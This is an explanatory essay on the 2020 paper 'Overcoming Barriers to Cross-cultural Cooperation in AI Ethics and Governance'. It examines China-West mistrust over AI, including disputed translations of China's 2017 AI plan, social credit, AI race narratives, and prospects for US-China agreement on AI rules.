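# "Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" (2020)

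## What does the paper argue, and why was it written?

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) is a paper by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, then working in Cambridge and Beijing. It appeared online in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on 15 May 2020, free to read, and the authors also published a Chinese version. It addresses the mistrust between China and the West over artificial intelligence. The authors think misunderstanding causes more of this mistrust than people usually suppose. They also argue that countries can agree on rules for AI without first agreeing on values, and that academics are well placed to help.

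In the paper, AI ethics covers questions about how people should develop and use AI, given its effects on wellbeing, autonomy, dignity and other values. AI governance is the practical work of securing ethical use through laws, standards, guidelines and institutions. The two overlap, since a set of ethical guidelines is a mild form of governance, and the authors mostly treat them as one field. Cross-cultural cooperation means groups from different cultures and nations working together so that AI benefits society. For example, engineers in several countries could build safe systems together, or a standards committee could hear from more than one region. Cooperation does not require the same rules everywhere. The authors want cultures to cooperate on deciding, among other things, which issues need a global standard and which are better left to vary.

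The paper uses "East" as shorthand for East Asia and "West" for Europe and North America. It concedes that the terms are flawed, and follows the philosopher Charles Ess in calling them products of colonial history more than accurate descriptions. Most of its examples concern China, and it mentions Japan and Korea only in passing.

### The setting, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan for a "new generation" of AI. The Royal Society (2021) summarised its goals as closing the technology gap with the leading countries by the end of 2020, bringing research and applications up to the leading level by 2025, and being a global leader by 2030. The paper later used English translations of the 2030 goal as one of its main examples of misunderstanding. In the plan, China also promised to take part in the global governance of AI and to deepen cooperation on international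 rules, but this promise drew much less notice abroad.

American writers and officials were by then describing AI as a contest between countries that one of them would win. A 2017 article in *Foreign Policy* called it the next space race. Patrick Shanahan, the US deputy secretary of defence, told staff in an email that where others talked about the threat from AI, "we want to be the threat". In 2019 Kiron Skinner, director of policy planning at the State Department, described the rivalry with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". This race framing was a large part of the reason for the new paper, and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already criticised it in a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity, announced the new paper, the authors said that race narratives were multiplying. These often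 came with a belief that the regions' values could never be reconciled, and the authors feared that the combination would ruin any prospect of cooperation.

Over the same years, governments, companies and institutes were writing principles for AI. In her foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, counted more than 180 sets and called them largely repetitive. One set especially relevant here is the Beijing AI Principles, which a team led by Zeng published in May 2019, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. China Daily reported that the bodies behind them were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Nesta,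 a British innovation foundation, China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed the document, and its contents are close to existing international principles.

The drafters published it in English as well, which TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology, thought was significant. Many Chinese researchers could read Western ethics statements, but few people outside China knew that Tencent and Baidu had made any of their own.

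### The authors

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone contributed equally to the paper, and both held posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution, had been the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He has since directed a Cambridge programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI and co-chaired the international governance programme of China's World AI Conference. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he has also advised the OECD, the United Nations and the UK Government up to ministerial level. Whittlestone left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was its head of AI policy by 2023. That year, TIME reported that she was advising British officials before the government's AI summit and had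 taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese AI researchers.

Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds the most public posts of the five. His own list, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, includes several that predate the paper, such as seats on a World Health Organization expert group and China's national committee on AI governance (both 2019). He joined UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics in 2020 and later the UN's advisory body on AI. In July 2023 he addressed the UN Security Council on AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

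The other two authors are philosophers. Yang Liu works on probability and decision theory, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Yang Liu*, and later took another post at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Zhe Liu teaches at Peking University and, according to the centre's profile *Zhe Liu*, directed a project on standards for robot ethics in 2017 and 2018.

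The authors had a stake in their conclusions. All but Whittlestone belonged to the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, an affiliation disclosed in a footnote, and the Centre exists to support the kind of joint research that the paper recommends. One author had also led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which the paper uses as part of its evidence that Chinese and Western thinking overlap. The overlap may be real, but a text written partly to open a dialogue with foreigners is weaker evidence of what Chinese institutions do than a law or a court record would be.

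### What the paper rests on

The authors drew on existing literature and a workshop, "Cross-cultural trust for beneficial AI", held in Cambridge on 11 and 12 July 2019. They collected no data. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI* describes an invitation-only meeting that aimed to address obstacles to international cooperation and connect existing efforts at dialogue between China and the West. Three Cambridge bodies supported it: that centre, the Leverhulme Centre and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College.

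The paper's footnote on the workshop lists participants from the universities of Cambridge and Bath in Britain and Keio University in Japan. Those from China came from the universities of Hong Kong, Peking and Fudan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China Center. No American university is listed, which is awkward because the mistrust that the authors stress most is between scholars, technologists and policymakers in the USA and China. The authors do say that the participants had worked on projects across Europe, North America and Asia, and they don't claim that the group represented any region.

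Some of the paper's evidence comes from remarks made at the meeting, which ran under the Chatham House Rule. The rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several participants described workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants, or events about what should be done about China. Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to picture the whole West as the United States. These reports are believable, but because readers can't find out who made them or how common the experience was, they are more useful as leads for research than as findings.

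### The barriers

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues name mistrust as the first obstacle to cooperation. They trace it partly to political tension between the USA and China, which had grown in recent years and fed the framing of AI development as a race. They also trace it to the idea that different philosophical traditions have left the two sides with incompatible values, especially on privacy. They list recent causes of concern in both countries: the political influence of American technology giants, China's social credit system, the use of AI in American immigration control and criminal risk assessment, and its use in China to track the Uighur minority.

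A second obstacle is that a broad group of experts and officials may agree on an ethical framework but have no power to hold the USA, China or their largest companies to it.

The authors also consider which rules should be global and which should be local. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in healthcare differently, so the authors think regional standards there may be both possible and necessary. They see a need for international agreement in cases such as military AI. If machines gather information, decide and respond faster than people can judge, a conflict may escalate without anyone wanting it to, yet each country may still gain an advantage by building them. The authors also see a need for agreement wherever one region builds a system that another uses. They want to avoid one or two nations imposing their values on everyone else.

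The remaining barriers are practical: language, distance and immigration restrictions, made worse by the fact that most scientific publishing is in English.

### The argument in six steps

The authors do not number their premises, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The world needs cooperation on AI. It would spread the benefits and let researchers share expertise. Without it, competing states and firms may invest too little in safety. Products that cross borders, such as search engines and autonomous vehicles, also have to work under many sets of rules.
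2. Mistrust is one of the biggest barriers to that cooperation.
3. Misunderstanding feeds the mistrust, at least in part. The authors point to Western beliefs about Chinese privacy law, social credit and the 2017 plan, and to Chinese beliefs about the West.
4. The disagreement that remains once people understand each other need not prevent cooperation. Some areas of AI need no common rule, and where one is needed, people can support it for different reasons.
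5. Networks of experts can influence powerful states and companies. Arms control in the Cold War and the protection of the ozone layer are the main precedents.
6. Academics should therefore act, through joint research, translation, conferences that move between continents, and exchange programmes for young researchers.

Steps 3 and 4 are independent. Correcting false beliefs would reduce the disagreement between China and the West, while practical agreements would let them cooperate despite the disagreement that remains. Someone who thinks the two sides already understand each other well can reject step 3 and still accept step 4.

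Step 5 has no such backup. If experts cannot influence governments and firms, academics in Cambridge and Beijing could understand each other perfectly and still change very little. Yet the authors say least about this step. They leave a full discussion of power between states and companies outside the paper's scope and, in the limitations section, call for more research on it.

Step 3 also contains a small gap in reasoning. The authors claim that misunderstanding partly fuels mistrust, and conclude that correcting misperceptions "must therefore" be a first step towards trust. But a partial cause is not necessarily the one to treat first. They give a better reason a few pages later, which is that clearing away false beliefs would show where the real disagreements lie, and this is worth knowing however large those disagreements turn out to be.

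### Early reception and two readings of the thesis

The business broadcaster CNBC covered the paper, according to records from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Montreal institute included a summary in its October 2020 report. Three years later, Miranda Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, an article for *Noema* magazine, and wrote that it had received "surprisingly little attention" outside academic circles.

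The paper argues that misunderstandings "play a more important role" in undermining trust, "relative to fundamental disagreements, than is often supposed". This compares the actual importance of misunderstandings with how important people think they are. Alexandrine Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, written for the Montreal institute two months after publication, instead has the authors claiming that misunderstanding, alongside mistrust, is "often more of a barrier" to cooperation than "fundamental differences between regions".

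The gap between the two is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that most commentators put a tenth of the mistrust down to misunderstanding and the rest to differences of value, and that the true share is three tenths. The authors' sentence is then correct, and the stronger claim is false, since values still do more than twice as much of the damage. Royer's wording also sets mistrust beside misunderstanding, as if the two belonged on the same side of the scale. But some mistrust may come from real differences of value, and counting all of it against them settles the question in advance. (The same summary attaches the disputed translation of the 2017 plan to the Beijing AI Principles, a different document.)

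Gabbott quotes the original sentence accurately but overstates the paper's position in a different way, by crediting it with the view that a near-term settlement on international AI law is achievable. The paper expresses optimism about "greater" cooperation but gives no timetable for a treaty.

The rest of the text supports the weaker reading. The authors expect "deep and fundamental disagreements" to persist over the relations between individual, society and state, and over how closely civilian and military work should mix. They conclude only that misunderstandings "may play an important role" in fuelling mistrust. This weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test. Testing it would require estimating both how much misunderstanding contributes to mistrust and how much people think it does, and the authors measure neither. They offer a handful of cases in which, they argue, Western observers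 misunderstood China.

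## Does misunderstanding explain the mistrust between China and the West?

False beliefs about China can explain mistrust of it only if correcting them would make people trust China more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue, with varying success, that Western observers have held false beliefs about Chinese AI, but they say much less about how correcting those beliefs would affect the mistrust. Their simplest example is the widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research, which they say may have been wrong by a factor of ten, and their other examples are harder to judge.

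### The 2017 plan

According to the paper, the State Council's 2017 plan referred in the original Chinese to China becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions translated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told a summit in 2017 that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that its government had said so.

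The Chinese phrase in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, word for word "become world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean either *a* main centre or *the* main centre. The "a" that "Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" attributes to the original is a translator's choice, and so is the "the" it objects to. However, 主要 ("main" or "major") doesn't imply that there is only one. Earlier in the plan, the State Council used the same word in 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several.

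The softer reading is possible. "Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" takes it from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and from participants in its authors' workshop. In a passage that Gabbott quotes, Fu wrote that China wanted to be a global centre and "not 'the' only or exclusive center". She may well be right, but a former diplomat has an obvious reason to prefer the softer reading.

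English wordings of the goal varied from the start. On 20 July 2017, the Chinese government's website described it as "a global innovation center" in *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017). The Associated Press used "leading world center" in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*. A day later, the state broadcaster CGTN published a stronger phrase, "the world's premier AI innovation center", in Wang's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017). Wang credited Reuters with some of the material, so the wording may not have come from a Chinese source. The translation that the paper criticizes, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), came out on 1 August.

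The words around the phrase matter more than its article. In the clause just before it, the State Council set the goal that China's AI theory, technology and applications should reach a world-leading level (世界领先水平) overall. A few lines later, in DigiChina's translation, it wanted China to be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The opening paragraph lists building a "first-mover advantage" among the plan's purposes. All three ideas also appear in the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' English translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

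These passages also weaken the paper's account of China's motives. Relying partly on Fu, it attributes the goals mainly to the needs of China's economy and society, and not necessarily to a wish for competitive superiority. Much of the plan concerns growth, ageing and health care, but the State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition and planned for its use in national defence. Schmidt exaggerated, since leading a field is different from dominating its industries, but the paper gives no evidence that he got the idea from a translation. An American official who read the mildest accurate translation would still learn that China meant to reach the front of the field by 2030.

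### Privacy

The authors say the common Western belief that Chinese companies can do as they like with personal data may be out of date. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed its data privacy standards, and it investigated 683 over the year. A month later the industry ministry listed 41 apps that would have to change. The authors add that Chinese observers also err when they overlook how far European privacy rules differ from American ones.

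Later events strengthened this part of the case. China's Personal Information Protection Law came into force on 1 November 2021. It requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for handling personal data, and it lets people ask to see, correct and delete what a company holds. Fines can reach 5% of annual revenue. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under this law and two others. When Gabbott wrote in 2023, the United States had no general federal privacy law.

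But much of the Western worry is about the Chinese state, and the new laws are less reassuring on that point. The 2021 law covers government bodies, but lets them handle people's data without telling them if doing so would interfere with official duties. Another 2021 law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or the state security services seek data for national security or criminal investigations. The paper's own example has the same problem, because the ministry that banned the apps also runs the police. In the 2017 plan, the State Council valued AI partly because it could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to keep society stable.

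Someone who learns all this will understand China better but may not trust it more. They will know that Chinese law restrains companies more than they had thought, and that it leaves the state a great deal of freedom.

### Social credit

Western reports often described social credit as a single score that the Chinese state would give each of its 1.4 billion citizens. "Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" cites scholars who found that it was a collection of separate schemes, in which financial institutions produced most of the scores and many measures dealt with fraud and corruption in local government.

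Later research supports the paper on the main point. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes a fragmented system that deals mainly with whether companies obey regulations. Individuals can still suffer from it, since people whom the courts blacklist for failing to comply with judgments can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. But the single national score was a myth, and belief in it is the paper's best example of a misperception.

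Better information can reduce trust, as Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) show in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. In their experiment with 750 college students in three Chinese regions, telling students about the social credit system's potential for repression lowered their support for it, while stressing its role in keeping social order did not raise support. The students were judging their own government, so the result doesn't transfer directly to foreigners.

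### Shared principles and public attitudes

The fourth case is about what the two sides have in common. The Beijing AI Principles call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", and the paper finds the same themes in Western documents. Gabbott adds two later examples. An industry alliance close to the Chinese government wants AI not to leave disadvantaged people worse off, and the White House's draft AI Bill of Rights calls for developers to protect communities from algorithmic discrimination.

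The lists of principles do overlap in wording, but this is weak evidence of agreement because they rarely specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. If the police wanted to search every camera in a city for a suspect's face, two governments that both endorse privacy and public safety could reach opposite decisions, and each could defend its decision from its own list. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* acknowledges this, and uses privacy and security as its example of values that cultures may rank differently. It cites *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, which found a similar pattern in 84 documents. Their drafters converged on terms such as transparency and fairness but disagreed about what these meant and how to apply them.

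Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI legislation, told Gabbott that the two diverged most over the Confucian value of harmony, for which she found no European parallel.

Opinion polls show a wide gap in attitudes to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University included in its *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the general population, which may account for part of the gap. In any case, people with the same values can disagree about what AI will do.

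The poll also did not measure what each public believed about the other. The paper relies instead on a 2015 analysis by Johnston and Shen, who found that Americans and Chinese both held misperceptions about the other nation's characteristics. They studied national traits in general, so it remains unclear how much these misperceptions affect trust over AI.

### When rivals understand each other

A sceptic could accept all these corrections and still reject the paper's claim that misunderstanding explains much of the mistrust. The sceptic could argue that the United States and China distrust each other because they understand each other quite well.

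There is good evidence that at least some Chinese mistrust comes from an accurate reading of US policy, including the belief that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI. In January 2025 Axios reported that the Biden administration had calculated its moves "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and those moves included restrictions on advanced chips. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America recalls a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai who said that this opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

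A numerical example, which does not come from the paper, helps separate cases where correcting beliefs would work from those where it wouldn't. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. On average, restraint then earns A 4*p*, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

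Now suppose there is an 80% chance that B will choose restraint, but A thinks the chance is 50%. A expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. With the correct estimate, A would expect 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it would choose restraint. The misperception causes the race, and correcting it on both sides could stop the race.

The result changes if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. The expected payoff from racing is now 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint for every possible *p*. Each state races even if it is certain that the other will show restraint, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Perfect mutual understanding doesn't help, because each can see that the other would gain by breaking a promise. This is called a commitment problem, a failure to cooperate that persists because neither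 side can bind itself to keep its word. Inspections or penalties might solve it if they reduced the payoff for racing alone to less than 4.

Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on what a state expects to gain by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The research organisation RAND has built a formal model in which states weigh the benefits of moving first against the risks. An article on deterrence for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes something like the second version, in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The paper's own example of military AI is similar, because each country may gain by building systems that endanger both.

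However, the 5 is also a belief and could be wrong. Another Lowy Institute article argues that the first country to build superintelligence might not win a decisive advantage, since Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could end with humans losing control of AI, which would leave the winner with nothing worth having. If they are right, governments that expect a large prize have misjudged the technology more than each other. Scientists from the two countries could work together to correct that error, but studying each other's culture would do little to help.

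### Who gains from the race framing

ÓhÉigeartaigh has since given more weight to interests than the 2020 paper did. In 2023 he told Gabbott that if there was a race, "it's between U.S. tech companies", and that he worried about firms using China as a reason to move faster than they should. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

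The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, gives many examples of firms using the story in their lobbying. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models used money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for looser copyright rules on training data, among other things. Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

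A warning can be true even if people profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of those who give this one are sincere. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the framing largely to officials and commentators who think AI's military uses are vital to national security, a view people can hold without making money from it.

China's main AI policy, the 2025 "AI+" initiative, suggests that its priority is adopting AI rather than racing to AGI. For example, it aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Transformer, the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The five-year plan of March 2026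 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, far less than the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

Several scholars have reached the same conclusion, though not all independently. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that no such race had yet begun. They and Rendall then made a similar case, based partly on ÓhÉigeartaigh's work.

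On the other side, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba's AI business have said that they are pursuing AGI. The second Lowy article calls the Chinese efforts "doggedly in pursuit" of the American ones. Rendall and colleagues point to an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, but they limit their claim to what China says and does in public, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contest between the two superpowers as a real and barely controlled race. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, takes the middle position that the competition is genuine but that describing it as a dash for AGI is incomplete. This position fits the public evidence best, because China competes hard in AI but there is little sign so far that its government has organised that effort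 around reaching AGI first.

That could change if Chinese leaders come to believe that the Americans are racing. In the first version of the numerical example, a state that expects its rival to race will race too. If China did so, American fears that it is racing would no longer be a misperception.

Better translation can do only so much to correct a false belief that someone profits from. Beijing's softer English wording of the 2017 goal was free online twelve days before the translation that the paper blames, but the stronger reading spread anyway. The translators were hardly trying to start a race. One of the four, Paul Triolo, later criticised the race framing in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* the team recalled that one of its early analyses had called the plan "not a moonshot". The paper recommends publishing several good translations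 of important documents. This would help careful readers see where a phrase is ambiguous, but it would also let lobbyists choose the most alarming version.

Translation is most useful to people with nothing to gain from how China is portrayed, such as a journalist or a legislator's adviser who wants to check what a Chinese policy contains. It is less useful with a company that cites China to win a looser copyright rule, because the company would want that rule whatever the Chinese policy contained.

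## Can people who disagree about values agree on rules for AI?

Some disagreements between China and the West would remain even if each side understood the other perfectly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think countries could still cooperate by letting some rules vary from country to country and agreeing on others, even if their reasons differ.

### Which rules should be common?

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" would allow regional standards in health care. A hospital in one country might want a diagnostic system to report a terminal illness to the patient first, while a hospital elsewhere might want it to tell the family first. Neither loses anything from the other's practice, so a single global rule would override one culture's preference for no benefit.

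Countries need common rules for military AI because a country that lets software choose targets endangers its neighbours, whatever laws those neighbours have. But powerful states have been reluctant to accept such rules. According to the paper, 28 countries supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2018, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one. China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not their development.

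Many products raise both local and shared questions. If a Chinese company sells a diagnostic system to a hospital in Kenya, the hospital can decide who the system should tell about a diagnosis. But the hospital also needs a way to check that the system works, and a shared standard would help.

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" cites China's 2019 governance principles, which call for dialogue "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", as a model for deciding together which questions are local. This approach suits the hospitals, whose patients may well prefer the local rule, but works badly in other cases. A government could describe the tracking of an ethnic minority as a local practice that deserves respect, and the paper offers no clear test for rejecting that claim.

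### Two kinds of agreement

The paper draws on two American thinkers to argue that people can agree on rules without sharing values. One is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who in 1995 described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a particular case or rule while disagreeing about the principles behind it. For example, two judges might agree that a factory should pay for polluting a river, one because it would deter other factories and the other because the owner wronged the people downstream. They can sign the same judgment without agreeing on the purpose of damages.

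The philosopher John Rawls set a stricter standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that the parties keep only while it serves their interests. His example was a treaty between two rival states, each ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed.

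The paper treats overlapping consensus and incompletely theorized agreement as related and moves quickly from one to the other, but they would have different results for AI. Two governments could agree never to let software launch a nuclear missile, one because it fears accidents and the other because it wants its generals to obey. That would be an incompletely theorized agreement. It would be an overlapping consensus only if each government also thought the rule morally right and would keep it even when breaking it was to its advantage.

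### Would the shared rules be too thin?

The paper's main evidence that an overlapping consensus can cross cultures comes from a 1996 discussion of human rights by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Western arguments for rights usually start from the human agent, whose dignity and ability to choose give each person a special place in the world. Buddhist thought gives the individual agent much less importance, but Taylor found that reformist Buddhists in Thailand could reach similar norms from the principle of nonviolence. A liberal and a Buddhist can support the same ban on torture, the liberal because torture violates the victim's dignity and the Buddhist because it is violence.

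Liberals and people committed to nonviolence can easily agree about torture, because both condemn the act itself. They might find it harder to agree on a right to insult someone's religion, which a liberal can defend as free choice but which a commitment to nonviolence supports less.

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2009 that norms that different traditions justify differently risk becoming too "thin". If drafters remove everything that any tradition disputes, the norm may have no moral content left. Every government could sign a statement that AI should respect human dignity, for example, and then carry on as before. Johnny Søraker had considered a similar objection in 2006, worrying that agreements reached through pragmatic arguments might be fragile because they lacked the moral substance to hold them together.

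ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues follow Søraker's own answer to the objection and argue that a norm becomes more robust when people can justify it from several philosophical perspectives. But they don't defend every such agreement, and they share Wong's concern that cultures may agree for reasons with little moral content.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) is more convincing about whether a norm is justified than about whether it will last. If thinkers who share few premises reach the same norm, it probably doesn't depend on one tradition's mistake. But an agreement between two states fails when either stops supporting it.

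Support from several traditions makes an agreement stronger if each country has more than one reason to keep it, but not if each country depends on a different one. Suppose, for illustration, that any one reason for a norm has an 80% chance of still persuading people in ten years. A country with two independent reasons will keep the norm unless both fail, so its chance of keeping it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If an agreement needs two countries and each has only one reason, independent of the other's, its chance of surviving is 0.8², or 64%. If both countries shared a single reason that succeeded or failed in both places at once, the chance would be 80%.

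The reply also leaves Wong's objection largely unanswered, because a norm can have many supporters and still forbid nothing. Sunstein's approach handles this problem better, since a rule that no AI system may order a nuclear launch has definite content whatever its supporters think about human dignity. The authors want agreement on "practical guidelines" as well as norms, and their case is strongest when those guidelines are specific.

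### The nuclear precedent

The paper cites the "Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty" as evidence that countries can make practical agreements without settling fundamental ethical questions. The treaty, formally called the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 2017 and came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

The treaty supports the paper's general point, because its members disagree about many other things. But none of them had nuclear weapons to give up when they joined, so an equivalent treaty on advanced AI would not include the United States or China.

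The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it at the start, and China and France joined in 1992. These governments had very different ideologies, but all five could keep their nuclear weapons and had an interest in stopping other countries from getting them.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes another Cold War case. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The Americans would be safer if nobody could set off a Soviet bomb without orders, and they didn't need to share Soviet values to see this.

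### Where rivals might start

If shared interests are enough, it is important to know where they lie. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they read in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience. They sorted 430 passages by the risks and governance methods discussed, and two of the researchers judged how far the countries agreed on each.

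| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

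The strong agreements are easy to reach, since almost any government can favour reliable products and consultation. Liability and disclosure, which could cost companies a lot, are in the bottom row.

Two countries' approaches to AI can overlap moderately but have quite different aims. A Chinese state-linked think tank tests whether models will give out information on hazardous chemicals, but it classes this information as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model would increase someone's ability to make a weapon. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to answer a forbidden question and still help a chemist who asked a subtler one.

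The weak result on privacy fits poorly with the 2020 paper, which used privacy as an example of a difference that people oversimplify. However, Siddiqui and colleagues focused on AI policy and acknowledge that they may have missed agreement in related laws, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

Their American evidence is also out of date, because it relied heavily on Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this and expect some continuity in American policy, but part of the overlap they found in 2024 was with a policy no longer in force.

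Bucknall and colleagues, who include Siddiqui, studied the dangers of working together. They considered whether joint research on AI safety might:

- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- help a rival to catch up or get ahead;
- expose sensitive information;
- give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these four risks to four areas of research and judged verification and shared protocols less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Shared protocols include common standards for reporting incidents. Both mostly concern things the parties already know. With shared infrastructure, a computing cluster for safety research can also train a dangerous model. In a joint evaluation,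 a method for testing what a model can do at its best may show a rival how to get more out of its own.

These were expert judgments about risk, and the researchers did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. Still, they think verification would be especially valuable between rivals, because it could ease the commitment problem. But a country that helped design the checking system might build in a secret way to cheat, so they suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws.

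### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, as well as the risk of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. It set no specific rules for either country. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. China did not sign a joint statement by governments at the Seoul summit that month, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges.

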